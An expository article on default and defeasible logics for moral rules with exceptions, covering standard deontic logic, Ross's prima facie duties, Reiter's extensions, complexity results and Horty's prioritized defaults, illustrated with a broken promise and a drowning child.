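# Default logic and defeasible logic for moral rules with exceptions

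## Moral rules with exceptions

Default logic and defeasible logic are two families of formal systems for reasoning with rules that normally hold but have exceptions. The standard example is that birds fly, but penguins are birds that do not. Most moral rules work in much the same way, so both families are used in deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes this as the branch of logic concerned with how notions like obligation, permission and prohibition contribute to which conclusions follow from which premises. Some philosophers and computer scientists also want to use these systems to program moral rules into machines.

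Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café at noon. On the way you pass a canal where a child is drowning, and saving the child would make you miss the appointment. Nearly everyone agrees that you should save the child. In a second case, there is no child, but your friend phones at eleven to say that you needn't come. In a third, there is no child or phone call, and you stay at home because you don't feel like going out. In all three cases, you made a promise and did not turn up.

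In the canal story, the duty to rescue overrides the promise, meaning that a stronger rule defeats it by requiring something incompatible. The phone call undercuts the promise by removing its force without creating a contrary duty, so you may stay away or go and drink coffee by yourself. In the sofa case, nothing defeats the promise, and you violate it. That afternoon, you owe your friend an explanation for the canal, nothing after the phone call, and an apology for the sofa. A logic of moral rules is of little use unless it distinguishes these cases, which the best-known deontic logic does not do.

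### Standard deontic logic

In the usual notation, O(p) means that p is obligatory and P(p) means that p is permissible, where p is a sentence about what happens, here "you meet your friend at noon". A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, written O(¬p), where ¬ means "not". Classical systems define P(p) as ¬O(¬p), so p is permissible when it is not prohibited. Logicians call this weak permission, to distinguish it from permission that a rule expressly grants.

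Standard deontic logic rests on a simple picture. Sort all the ways the world could be into acceptable ones and the rest, and assume that at least one is acceptable. Then O(p) is true when p holds in every acceptable world. Writing ∧ for "and", one can read three principles off the picture:

- Combination: if O(p) and O(q), then O(p ∧ q).
- Inheritance: if p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q).
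- No conflict: O(p) and O(¬p) are never true together. Put another way, whatever is obligatory is also permissible.

Combination and inheritance follow from defining the obligatory as what holds in every acceptable world. If p and q both hold in all of these worlds, so do p ∧ q and anything that p implies. The no-conflict principle follows from the assumption that at least one acceptable world exists, since p cannot be both true and false in that world.

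Philosophers dispute inheritance even where no duties conflict. *Deontic Logic and Ethics* (Nair 2021) discusses Michael Zimmerman's case of a man whose former girlfriend has invited him to her wedding. His best option is to accept and behave himself, and his worst is to accept and misbehave, which is what he would do if he accepted. Inheritance lets us infer "he ought to accept" from "he ought to accept and behave". Actualists, who judge an act by what would happen if it were done, deny this conclusion.

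For the drowning child, though, the trouble starts with the no-conflict principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* identify with the system's D axiom. Your promise gives O(p). You also ought to save the child, and saving the child means missing the appointment, so inheritance gives O(¬p). (Strictly, this step needs the incompatibility of the two acts as one of the logic's fixed truths.) An obvious response is to drop the no-conflict principle, admit that duties sometimes collide and keep everything else. Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, sets out the short proof that this fails. Let q be any sentence you like, and read → as "if … then":

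1. O(p), because you promised.
2. O(¬p), because the rescue excludes the meeting.
3. O(p ∧ ¬p), from lines 1 and 2 by combination.
4. O(p ∧ ¬p) → O(q), by inheritance, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence.
5. O(q), from lines 3 and 4.

So you ought to burn down the café. Since q can be any statement, the same proof shows that you also ought to leave it standing. No line of the proof uses the no-conflict principle, so dropping that principle does not block the proof. Keeping it does not help either, because lines 1 and 2 then contradict an axiom, and everything follows directly from the contradiction.

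Logicians have tried to block the proof at different steps. One approach is to combine obligations only where p and q are jointly possible, which blocks line 3. Another is to let an obligation pass to its consequences only if the obligatory thing is also permissible, which blocks line 4. A third is to give up the classical law that a contradiction implies everything. Wright illustrates a problem with this third approach. Smith ought to fight in the war or perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight. Clearly he ought to perform alternative service, but most logics that tolerate contradictions cannot derive this because they lack the step from "f or a" and "not f" to "a".

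Wright's more general complaint about these repairs is that they treat contradictions "like icebergs around which reasoning proceeds gingerly". The repairs stop the explosion, but both obligations remain and the logic doesn't require a choice between them. Wright is concerned with law, where a court has to rule one way or the other. The complaint seems at least as strong in the canal case. Even if absurd conclusions no longer follow, someone who learns that she both ought and ought not to meet her friend still doesn't know whether to jump in.

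### Why adding facts does not help

Standard deontic logic, like classical logic, is monotonic, which means that if a set of premises yields a conclusion, any larger set containing those premises also yields it. This is because each line of a proof is either a premise or follows from earlier lines, so the proof remains valid when new premises are added.

The rule "if you promised, then O(p)" and the fact that you promised together imply O(p). O(p) still follows whatever facts you add, such as that a child is drowning, that your friend has phoned to release you, or that you are on the sofa ignoring your promise. This is the right answer when you are on the sofa, because ignoring a duty does not cancel it, but it is plainly wrong after the phone call. Adding a second rule, "if your friend releases you, then it is not the case that O(p)", does not solve the problem, because the first rule still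 implies O(p) and the two conclusions contradict each other.

The "if … then" of classical logic also fits moral rules poorly because it is true whenever its second half is true, even if the two halves are unrelated. Hansson (2013), in *The Varieties of Permission*, imagines a woman called Xiu-xiu who has a blue shirt and may read classified documents. It does not follow that there is a rule under which people with blue shirts, or even Xiu-xiu in hers, may read classified documents. Moral rules therefore need a separate conditional with weaker logical laws.

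One way to get such an arrow is to treat conditional obligation as basic and write O(p / a) for "p is obligatory, given a". In a survey in *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2021), Xavier Parent names two laws this operator should not obey if rules are to have exceptions. The first is strengthening of the antecedent, which lets you infer "you ought to go, given that you promised and a child is drowning" from "you ought to go, given that you promised". The second is factual detachment, which lets you infer a plain "you ought to go" from "you ought to go, given that you promised" and "you promised". In the systems Parent surveys, O(p / a) is true when p holds in all the best worlds in which a holds. Both laws fail in these systems, because the best worlds with a promise are ones where you go to the café, while the best worlds with a promise and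 a drowning child are ones where you go into the canal.

But an agent needs something like detachment. A person who has promised, and knows of nothing that stands in the way, should be able to conclude that she ought to set off, and to retract that conclusion when she reaches the canal. This requires a nonmonotonic logic, in which new premises can remove old conclusions. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, described such conclusions as beliefs which "may well be modified or rejected by subsequent observations".

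Reiter was writing about beliefs, and his logic fits morality imperfectly. When you learn that the bird is a penguin, you completely drop the belief that it flies. It is much less clear that your promise loses all its force when you find the child.

### Ross on prima facie duty and duty proper

The standard account of what is left over comes from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the second chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) discusses an example very close to the one above, in which someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and can prevent a serious accident, or help its victims, only by breaking the promise. Ross thinks that breaking it is justified. His opponents, G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, would agree, and would say it is justified because the rescue does more good. Ross replies with a case in which keeping a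 promise and helping a stranger would do exactly equal amounts of good. If only the total good mattered, you could toss a coin. Ross would not hesitate to keep the promise, and concludes that a promise counts for something in its own right.

A promise creates what Ross calls a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be your actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Your actual duty, or duty proper, depends on all the morally significant kinds to which the act belongs. Ross apologizes for the term "prima facie" because it suggests an appearance that may be illusory, while he means an objective feature of the situation. Many philosophers now prefer to speak of pro tanto obligations, which count in favour of an act but which other considerations can outweigh, and of all-things-considered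 obligations, which remain after all considerations have been weighed.

Ross lists duties of fidelity to one's promises, reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence and self-improvement, and a duty not to injure others, which he takes to be more stringent than the duty to benefit them. He does not claim that the list is complete. The duty to keep a promise remains even when we break it to relieve someone's distress. Ross writes that even when we are sure we should break the promise, we do not for a moment stop recognizing a prima facie duty to keep it.

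With the two kinds of obligation in hand, the stories about the café come apart:

| Story | Pro tanto obligation to meet your friend | All-things-considered obligation to meet your friend |
|---|---|---|
| A child is drowning | Yes | No: you ought to save the child |
| Your friend releases you | No | No |
| You stay on the sofa | Yes | Yes, and you violate it |

This also explains why a single O gave such odd results. After the child appears, the pro tanto obligation should remain but the all-things-considered obligation should not, and standard deontic logic uses the same symbol for both. The conflict also seems less alarming, because two pro tanto obligations can require incompatible acts without contradiction, as long as the logic does not combine them into an obligation to do the impossible.

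Philosophers disagree about how well Ross explained the relation between prima facie duty and duty proper. *More Right than Wrong* argues that he fails entirely to make sense of it, and proposes to drop duty proper and speak only of what we have most duty to do. *What Are Prima Facie Duties?* argues that much of what he wrote in introducing prima facie duty is misleading, but that the theory behind it is coherent and is better expressed by the modern notion of a reason for action. Both versions allow a consideration to be outweighed and still have force, which is the feature that matters for a logic.

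Ross also makes a claim that is harder for a logician to accommodate. He holds that the general principles of prima facie duty are self-evident, like the axioms of arithmetic, but that no principle leads from them to a verdict on a particular act. He compares judging an act to judging a poem. We see that a poem is beautiful in some respects and not in others, but our opinion of the whole does not follow logically from these observations. If Ross is right, no logic can derive from the principles alone that the child comes before the coffee. Somebody has to supply that judgment, and the logic can then be used to derive what follows from it.

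Hansson suggests giving every norm a degree of overriding power, as a number or a place in an order, so that the stronger norm prevails, with some extra provision for ties. He finds traces of such degrees in English, where "must" is more stringent than "ought" and "ought" more stringent than "should". A fixed order between whole types of duty would not satisfy Ross, who thinks that promises normally come before benevolence, and that benevolence wins only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. The ranking therefore has to apply to fairly specific rules or vary with the circumstances.

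### Writing the exceptions into the rule

Nonmonotonic logic would be unnecessary here if one could state the rule about promises in full. One might argue that "Keep your promises" is false as it stands and should be replaced by a longer rule: if you promised, and no child is drowning, and your friend has not released you, and so on, then O(p). This rule has no exceptions because its conditions already include them, so ordinary monotonic logic can handle it. Hansson quotes a version of the idea from Al-Hibri, who suggested in 1980 that a prima facie obligation is conditional on one morally significant circumstance and an actual obligation on all of them.

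The method works well for a single exception. Hansson observes that people may travel where they want unless a court has sentenced them to prison or some other restraint. One can treat this as a permission that a stronger obligation overrides, or begin the permission with "if a person is not subject to legal restrictions". The second way looks simpler.

Hansson gives the example of a promise to meet your six-year-old nephew, who is arriving alone at the railway station. On the way you find an accident victim who needs mouth-to-mouth resuscitation, which seems to excuse you from being on time. But you recognize the victim as someone with a deadly disease that spreads through blood. He is bleeding from the mouth and you have a sore lip, so you may refrain from resuscitating him. If you can do nothing else for him, you are again obliged to meet your nephew. Each new fact reverses the previous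 verdict, and more facts could be added. A complete rule about promises would need an exception for accidents, an exception to that exception for infectious victims, and so on. It would also have to include every stronger rule that might interfere with it, so nobody could state the duty to keep a promise without mentioning murder, rape and the prevention of wars.

The same difficulty arose with the rule that birds can fly. In a 1982 address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Marvin Minsky doubted that mathematical logic could cope with common sense, and cited the inference that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. John McCarthy's reply, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), lists exceptions to the rule, including flightless species, birds with a wing in plaster, dead birds and those exceptions "that no-one has yet proposed". One can add a known exception to a rule at any time,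 but not one that nobody has thought of.

A second problem is that the rule would be hard to apply even if the list of exceptions were complete. To derive O(p) from the long version in classical logic, you must first establish every condition, and nearly all of them are negative. You have to show that no child is drowning along your route, that your friend has not left a message you haven't heard, and that nobody at the next corner needs resuscitation. Ignorance on a single point blocks the conclusion, so a person who reasoned this way could rarely conclude that she ought to do anything. People instead assume that nothing is wrong until they learn otherwise, and a conditional in classical logic cannot express that.

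Some exceptions, such as release from a promise, do have a definite form. Hansson gives a rule for obligations that hold until a particular person revokes them: *a* is obligatory unless *i* has declared that it is not. If *i* is your friend, the rule covers the phone call. But it is still an "unless" rule, and if you may rely on it only after proving that no call came, the second problem recurs.

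Hansson concludes that weighing prima facie norms against each other suits the complexity of morality much better than complete lists do. His argument shows that nobody can write such a list in practice, which is weaker than showing that none exists. Weighing also takes work, since twenty rules, any two of which may conflict, make 190 pairs to rank, and someone has to decide each of them just as someone would have had to draft each exception. But one can state a defeasible rule in a single line and start using it, then rank it against another rule when the two first conflict. Adding a twenty-first rule doesn't require redrafting the other twenty.

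### How the logics developed

Modern deontic logic took shape with G. H. von Wright's work in the early 1950s, and the systems now called standard emerged in the 1960s, according to the historical survey by Hilpinen and McNamara in *Deontic Logic*. The logic of exceptions grew up separately, out of research on artificial intelligence. Reiter (1980) published default logic in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and from the later 1980s the philosopher Donald Nute developed defeasible logic, which ranks rules explicitly and includes rules that can only block conclusions. Deontic logicians began to borrow such techniques during the 1980s, when they took up prima facie norms and moral dilemmas. Most of the deontic versions date from the 1990s, when John Horty read conditional obligations as Reiter's defaults, and Nute and others added obligation to defeasible logic. The same decade brought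 much work on contrary-to-duty obligations, such as a duty to apologize, which arise when someone has violated another obligation. Gabbay and colleagues attribute most of the advances in deontic logic since about 1990 to contact with other fields, including computer science and legal theory. In July 2026 Casini, Meyer and colleagues, in *Deontic Defeasible Description Logic*, added obligations with exceptions to description logics, which computer scientists use for classifying things. Their example is the tax duties of PhD students, who need not pay unless they also have a job.

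## Default logic

Reiter left classical logic as it was and added a new kind of inference rule to it, which he called a default. A default has three parts:

premise : justification / conclusion

You may draw the conclusion if you have derived the premise and the justification is consistent with everything you accept, meaning that its negation does not follow. The rule about promises becomes

promised : meet / meet

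In words: if you promised to meet your friend, and nothing you accept rules out meeting your friend, conclude that you meet your friend. (The conclusion describes an act. Turning it into an obligation takes a further step, which Horty supplied.)

"Justification" is a slightly misleading name, since your reason for going to the café is the premise that you promised. You need evidence for that premise, but not for the justification that nothing will stop you, which only has to be consistent with what you believe. This removes one difficulty with the long rule about promises.

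Reiter's examples concern what is typical, such as birds flying, but a default need not rest on frequency. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) includes the presumption of innocence as the default "accused : innocent / innocent", which a court would keep even if most defendants were guilty.

In *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński point out that "most birds fly" differs from "if something is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that it flies, then it flies". A single flightless bird that nobody has noticed makes the second statement false but leaves the first one true. In their view, Reiter formalized the second kind of statement, which is partly about the reasoner's own knowledge, and mistook it for the first. The objection seems less serious for promises than for birds, because "keep your promises unless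 something stands in the way" was never a claim about most promises. But the default for promises still depends on what the reasoner knows. If you have promised to be at a café and a child is drowning out of your sight, it still implies that you should go to the café.

### The definition of an extension

A default theory is a pair (W, D), where W is a set of facts and D a set of defaults. An extension is a set of conclusions that one could reasonably end up with, given both. To define it, write Th(S) for everything that follows from a set of sentences S in classical logic, ∈ for "is in", ∉ for "is not in" and ⊆ for "is included in". The definition is Reiter's, and Thomas and Vollmer (2010), in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*, give it in this form. For any set of sentences S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set such that

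1. W ⊆ Γ(S);
2. Γ(S) = Th(Γ(S));
3. for every default α : β / γ in D, if α ∈ Γ(S) and ¬β ∉ S, then γ ∈ Γ(S).

A set E is an extension of (W, D) if and only if it is a fixed point of Γ, meaning that E = Γ(E).

S is a guess at the set of conclusions you will reach. You use it only to check which defaults have justifications consistent with it. Then you start from the facts and derive everything you can, using classical logic and the defaults that passed. If the result is exactly S, then S is an extension.

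Clause 3 requires the premise to be in Γ(S), because the premise has to be derived. It checks the justification against S, the guess, which must not contain the justification's negation. Since Γ(S) is the smallest set that meets the conditions, it contains only what the facts and the rules support.

In the simplest case, W contains only "promised" and D contains only the promise default. Suppose you guess only the promise and its logical consequences. This guess does not contain ¬meet, so the default applies and you derive "meet", which you had not guessed. Suppose instead you guess that you promised and do not meet your friend. Now the default does not apply and nothing else supports ¬meet, so you derive less than you guessed. If you guess Th({promised, meet}), the default applies and you derive exactly what you guessed, so this guess is an extension. It is the only one, because any guess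 that contains ¬meet leads to Th({promised}), and any guess that lacks it leads to Th({promised, meet}).

### The canal and the phone call

Now add the child. The new default is

drowning : rescue / rescue

and the facts are "promised", "drowning" and ¬(meet ∧ rescue), which states that you cannot do both. This theory has two extensions. In one you meet your friend. Since you cannot do both, ¬rescue follows, and the rescue default does not apply. In the other you save the child, ¬meet follows, and the promise default does not apply. A guess that contains neither ¬meet nor ¬rescue fails, because both defaults would apply and produce a contradiction. A guess that contains both fails too, because neither default would apply and nothing would support either sentence.

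This case also shows why the definition has to check justifications against E, the finished set of conclusions. Suppose you instead built up an extension in stages, which would be more natural, and checked each justification against what you had derived so far. Both defaults would pass, because "meet" and "rescue" are each consistent with the facts before you apply any default. You would then conclude that you do two things you cannot do together.

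An extension can be defined in stages. Let E₀ = W, and form each Eᵢ₊₁ from Th(Eᵢ) by adding the conclusion γ of every default α : β / γ for which α ∈ Eᵢ and ¬β ∉ E. Then E is an extension if it is the union of all the stages. Because the last condition refers to E rather than Eᵢ, the approximations depend on the extension they are supposed to approximate, as the lecture slides *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* point out. You therefore need a candidate for E before you can use the stages to test it.

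Applying one default at a time and checking again after each would avoid the trouble at the canal, but the phone call example shows why this method fails in general.

When your friend releases you, the default "promised : meet / meet" still applies, because being released is perfectly consistent with going to the café. The release has to appear in the justification:

promised : meet ∧ ¬released / meet

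With only the promise among the facts, this gives the same result as before. If you add "released", the justification contradicts the facts and the default no longer applies. The only extension is then Th({promised, released}), which contains neither "meet" nor ¬meet, whereas the rescue extension in the canal example contains ¬meet. Default logic can therefore distinguish overriding a rule, as when rescuing the child rules out the meeting, from undercutting it, as when the phone call only removes the support for the meeting.

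Suppose now that you haven't spoken to your friend, but you have a missed call from an hour before the appointment, and such calls normally mean that the meeting is off. Add the fact "missed call" and the default

missed call : released / released

If you apply the promise default before the default that concludes "released", you derive "meet" on the assumption that you have not been released, and then derive that you have. Checking defaults one at a time misses this conflict, because each check was correct when you made it. The fixed-point definition excludes this result because a guess that contains both "meet" and "released" stops the promise default from applying, so you cannot derive "meet" again. The only extension contains "released" and does not settle whether to meet.

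### Normal and semi-normal defaults

A default is normal if its justification is the same as its conclusion, as in "promised : meet / meet". It is semi-normal if its justification adds something to the conclusion, usually the denial of an exception, as in "promised : meet ∧ ¬released / meet".

Reiter at first claimed that all naturally occurring defaults were normal, but he withdrew the claim within the year. In *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, Reiter and Criscuolo (1980) found that it seemed to hold only when one looked at each default by itself. University students are typically adults, adults typically have jobs, and university students typically don't. If all three are written as normal defaults, the theory has two extensions for a student called Maureen, and she has a job in one of them. To remove that extension, Reiter and Criscuolo changed the rule about adults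 to "adult : employed ∧ ¬student / employed".

They made the change reluctantly, because Reiter had proved that every normal theory has an extension, and semi-normal theories come with no such guarantee. For a finite set of normal defaults and consistent facts, the reason is fairly simple. Start with the facts. Find a default whose premise you have derived and whose conclusion is consistent with what you have, and add the conclusion. Carry on until no default adds anything. Since the conclusion of a normal default is also its justification, adding one puts the other in the set as well. Its negation could get in later only by making the set inconsistent, and you check for that at every step, so no later step can undo an earlier one. When you finish, the defaults you have not used either lack their premises or have conclusions that contradict the set, so it passes the fixed-point test. (If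 the facts are inconsistent, everything follows from them, and the set of all sentences is the extension.)

The argument fails for semi-normal defaults. Applying the promise default adds "meet" but not ¬released, which is only assumed, so a later default may refute it. This is harmless in the missed call example, where one extension remains, but in other cases there is no extension.

The smallest examples use a default whose conclusion contradicts its own justification. "If nobody has called an ambulance, call one" is a sensible rule for people standing by a canal. Suppose someone writes it as

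drowning : ¬called / called

where "called" means that somebody has called an ambulance. This default is not even semi-normal. If an extension lacked "called", the default would apply and add it. If an extension contained "called", the default would not apply, and nothing else would support it. So there is no extension. The mistake is in the encoding, which uses one sentence for the situation before the call and the situation after it, and one can repair it by using two.

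A semi-normal example needs more rules. Three strangers reach the canal, and each has a rule about when to go in: Ann goes in unless Ben does, Ben unless Carla does, and Carla unless Ann does. Ann's rule is

drowning : Ann ∧ ¬Ben / Ann

and the other two have the same form. If Ann goes in, then Carla stays out, so nothing stops Ben, but in that case Ann should have stayed out. If Ann doesn't go in, then Carla does, so Ben doesn't, and now nothing stops Ann. Any two of these rules would have an extension. All three together have none, and you could not have discovered this by inspecting the rules one at a time.

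A skeptical reasoner accepts the sentences that every extension contains. If a default theory has no extensions, every sentence meets this condition trivially, so the reasoner accepts every moral conclusion, including contradictory ones.

Could one name exceptions and keep the guarantee? Reiter and Criscuolo describe a method that sometimes works. It requires the exception to be untypical, which is true of releases from promises. In place of the semi-normal rule, use two normal ones:

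promised : ¬released / ¬released

promised ∧ ¬released : meet / meet

After the phone call the first rule does not apply, so you never derive the premise of the second, and again you conclude nothing about the meeting. But with the semi-normal rule you only assumed that you had not been released, and now you conclude it whenever nothing shows that you have been. In the missed-call case, the default about missed calls supports "released" and the new default supports ¬released, so there are two extensions where the semi-normal version had one.

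### The cost of checking

Consistency checks free you from having to prove that each exception is absent, but no general procedure can carry them out in full first-order logic, which has "all" and "some". Reiter and Criscuolo note that consistency there is not even semi-decidable, meaning that no method can confirm it in every case where it holds.

Propositional logic, which is enough for the canal, always allows the checks, but they can take a long time. Deciding whether a set of propositional formulas is consistent is already NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to verify, but nobody knows a method of finding one that is fast in every case. Default reasoning is presumably harder still. According to Thomas and Vollmer, Gottlob and Stillman independently proved the main result in 1992:

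- Deciding whether a theory has an extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.
- Deciding whether some extension contains a given sentence (credulous reasoning) is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.
- Deciding whether every extension contains it (skeptical reasoning) is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP. It contains the problems you could solve by guessing an answer and verifying it quickly, if you also had a device that answered any NP question instantly. Π₂ᵖ contains the same problems with "yes" and "no" exchanged. The two layers of difficulty seem to come from the definition of an extension. You have to guess which defaults apply, then verify the guess by answering questions about consistency and logical consequence, which are themselves hard.

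These are worst-case results. With twenty defaults there are about a million combinations to try, which a computer can easily handle, but each further default doubles the number. In *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic*, Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2008) examined every possible choice of logical connectives and found six classes of difficulty for deciding whether an extension exists, the lowest of them trivial. For moral rules, the important connective is negation. Thomas and Vollmer show that if the formulas use only "and" and "or", a theory has at most one extension. Such a theory cannot represent the conflict at the canal, because you need "not" to state that you cannot do both things. Deciding whether an extension exists is NP-complete even when negation is the only connective.

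*On the Parameterized Complexity of Default Logic and Autoepistemic Logic* (2011) shows that if the network of connections among facts and defaults is close to a tree, in a sense the paper defines, the time needed to decide whether an extension exists grows linearly with the size of the theory, though the constant factor can be enormous. Several other restrictions that make ordinary consistency easy to decide do not make this problem easy. A set of moral rules might have the right structure if each rule interacts with only a few others, but rules as general as "do not harm anyone" interact with nearly everything. Another option is to restrict the form of the rules, as answer set programming does.

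Reiter and Criscuolo suggest giving up certainty. To check whether Tweety can fly, a program would start from what it knows about Tweety and follow the connections between facts up to a fixed distance. If it did not find "Tweety does not fly", it would assume that Tweety does. It would not have to check separately whether Tweety is a penguin, an ostrich or dead. People probably decide whether to keep an appointment in much the same way. They search briefly for reasons not to go, and set off if they find none. If they stop searching too early, they may miss a serious reason, such as somebody drowning who needs their help.

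### Two extensions and one decision

Default logic gives two extensions in the canal case and does not select one, even with unlimited computing time. Reiter and Criscuolo call it a fundamental premise of the logic that any extension is an acceptable set of beliefs. If any extension is also an acceptable plan, then walking on to the café is as acceptable as saving the child.

Neither standard way of drawing conclusions from several extensions solves this. A credulous reasoner accepts "meet" because one extension supports it, and "rescue" because the other does. A skeptical reasoner accepts only "meet or rescue", which rules out going home, as the bare facts alone do not, but doesn't imply "rescue".

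When defaults about what to believe conflict, one might prefer to draw no conclusion. Republicans are typically hawks, Quakers are typically pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Republican and a Quaker. Default logic gives one extension in which he is a hawk and one in which he is a pacifist. Denecker and colleagues object that we know in advance that at least one of the rules is wrong about Nixon, and perhaps both are, so applying neither would be more rational. Reiter and Criscuolo had the same intuition about a Quaker Republican, and rewrote the two defaults so that each named the other group as an exception.

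In the canal case, rewriting the defaults so that neither applies would be a bad solution. If Ross is right, both rules are correct here, since you have a duty to your friend and a duty to the child, and one matters more. With neither default in force, nothing would rule out going home, the only choice that violates both duties.

Adding more rules does not help either, as long as they are normal defaults. Reiter proved that normal theories are semi-monotonic, which means that if you add normal defaults to a normal theory, every old extension remains, possibly with new conclusions added. The plan of going to the café was in an extension before the duty of rescue was added, so it is still in one afterwards, and would be however many more normal defaults about the value of human life you added.

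You can remove it by making the child an exception to the rule about promises:

promised : meet ∧ ¬drowning / meet

Then the only extension is the one that includes saving the child. Reiter and Criscuolo handled Maureen this way, and it works well for one or two exceptions. But every new duty that outranks promises requires editing the rule about promises, and defeasible rules were supposed to make such editing unnecessary. Reiter and Criscuolo acknowledge the problem and propose software that would look for pairs of defaults that might conflict and prompt the designer to specify what should follow in each case.

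The exception can also apply when it should not. Suppose you cannot swim, a lifeguard has nearly reached the child, and you can do nothing useful. The rule about promises still does not apply, because the child is still drowning, even though nothing prevents you from keeping your promise. A duty to rescue should defeat the promise, but the fact that a child is drowning should not do so by itself. One can express this by leaving both defaults in their simple normal form and adding a separate statement that the rescue takes priority.

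## How one default defeats another

The philosopher John Horty worked out how to add such a statement of priority. In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty (2012) uses default logic to explain how reasons interact to determine what someone ought to do. He keeps only Reiter's normal defaults. Their justification repeats their conclusion, so he can leave it out and write the rule about promises as

promised → meet

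The arrow here marks a default, not the "if … then" of classical logic.

### Scenarios

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) sets out the basic version of Horty's system. A fixed priority default theory consists of a set W of facts, a set D of defaults and a ranking <, where δ < δ′ means that the default δ′ has priority over δ. A scenario S is any set of defaults from D, and you can think of it as the rules an agent decides to act on. Write Conc(S) for the conclusions of those defaults, ∪ for "together with" and ⊢ for "implies". Then, relative to S:

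- A default is triggered if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ its premise.
- A default is conflicted if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ the negation of its conclusion.
- A default δ is defeated if there is a triggered default δ′ such that δ < δ′, and W together with the conclusion of δ′ implies the negation of δ's conclusion.
- A default is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

S is a proper scenario if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to S. As with Reiter's extensions, you guess a set and check whether it meets the condition. Each proper scenario yields an extension, Th(W ∪ Conc(S)).

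In the canal case, the facts are again "promised", "drowning" and ¬(meet ∧ rescue). The defaults are promised → meet and drowning → rescue, and the rescue default has priority. With two defaults there are four scenarios to test:

| Defaults in the scenario | Defaults that are binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Rescue | No |
| Promise | Neither | No |
| Rescue | Rescue | Yes |
| Both | Neither | No |

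Without the ranking, the scenario containing only the promise default would also be proper, which gives Reiter's two extensions. With the ranking, the rescue default defeats the promise default even in that scenario, because a default only has to be triggered, not included in the scenario, to defeat another. An agent therefore cannot make her promise binding by ignoring the child.

The definition of "defeated" mentions W because saving a child contradicts meeting a friend only given the facts in W. Joris Graff also includes the facts when he summarizes Horty's logic in a paper in Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues' *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023). His wording still gives the wrong result in the lifeguard case, where you cannot help. If we add ¬rescue to the facts, the rescue default is still triggered, but its conclusion contradicts them. Together they imply everything, including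 ¬meet, so a rule you cannot act on defeats your promise and leaves you with no duty at all. One can fix this by letting a default defeat others only if its conclusion is consistent with the facts.

A further condition excludes defaults that are supported only by each other. If Ann goes in whenever Ben does, and Ben goes in whenever Ann does, a scenario with both defaults passes the test even though neither person has any other reason to go in. Reiter's definition avoids this by taking the smallest set. For scenarios, we must similarly require that you can reach the conclusions step by step from the facts.

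### From defaults to obligations

Horty defines obligation in terms of extensions. If there is one extension, you ought to do what it contains. If there are several, he offers two accounts. On the credulous account, O(p) holds if some extension contains p, and on the skeptical account, only if every extension does. Taken literally, both accounts also make it obligatory that the child is drowning, because extensions include the facts. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) compares systems that need not include the facts in their output.

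Horty calls the premise of a triggered default a reason for its conclusion. Your promise is therefore still a reason to meet your friend while the child is drowning, because the promise default is triggered even though it is defeated. This gives Ross's distinction a logical form, in which a pro tanto obligation corresponds to a triggered default and an all-things-considered obligation to a conclusion in the extension.

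The logic also handles the case of Smith, who ought to fight or perform alternative service, and ought not to fight. The two defaults do not conflict, so the extension contains both conclusions and therefore their consequence, "Smith performs alternative service".

Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, show that deriving Smith's reason for alternative service from his other reasons requires rules resembling combination and inheritance, which bring back a version of the old explosion. If you have promised Sam to meet him for a drink and promised Melissa not to, you can derive a reason to throw Sam into a canal. One cannot avoid this by denying that reasons conflict, since they obviously do. Horty's logic avoids it by deriving conclusions from reasons, but never reasons from other reasons.

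### Where rankings come from

We supplied the ranking in the canal case ourselves. Computer scientists have tried to derive rankings from the rules themselves, usually by specificity. If one rule's premise implies another's, the rule with the narrower premise takes priority. Penguins are birds, so the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds. Default logic does not do this on its own. In *Priorities on defaults with prerequisites, and their application in treating specificity*, Baader and Hollunder (1995) call this a major drawback.

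Rintanen's *On Specificity in Default Logic* computes priorities from a principle that Geffner and Pearl had used earlier: for every rule there is some context in which no other rule may defeat it. The bird rule applies whenever the penguin rule does, so if the bird rule had priority, it would defeat the penguin rule in every case. The penguin rule must therefore have priority. The bird rule doesn't need priority over the penguin rule, because the penguin rule can't defeat it when the bird is a sparrow.

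Specificity works for some moral rules. Suppose you have borrowed a friend's car keys. One rule requires you to return them when he asks, and another requires you to keep them if he is drunk when he asks. The second rule was plainly meant as an exception to the first, and specificity gives it priority.

One rule for doctors is that if a patient asks for her diagnosis, they should tell her. Another is that if she asks for a diagnosis that will distress her, they should withhold it to spare her. The second rule has the narrower premise, so by specificity doctors should give patients only good news. Most people today would say that the patient's right to know is more important. Her distress is a real consideration in some cases the honesty rule covers, but it isn't an exception to that rule.

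Rintanen's principle seems better suited to predictive rules about birds than to moral duties. A rule of thumb about penguins would be useless for prediction if it were always overridden, but a moral reason can be overridden every time and still matter. The patient's distress, for example, still gives the doctor a reason to choose her words carefully. In the canal case, specificity gives no answer, because neither "promised" nor "drowning" implies the other. Duties that arise from violations also have narrow premises, and they cause further trouble for specificity.

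Priorities can also come from outside the rules. Nair and Horty mention reliability, as when you trust a meteorologist more than a passerby about rain, and authority, as when national law overrides provincial law. You can state such priorities explicitly, as in defeasible logic's superiority relation.
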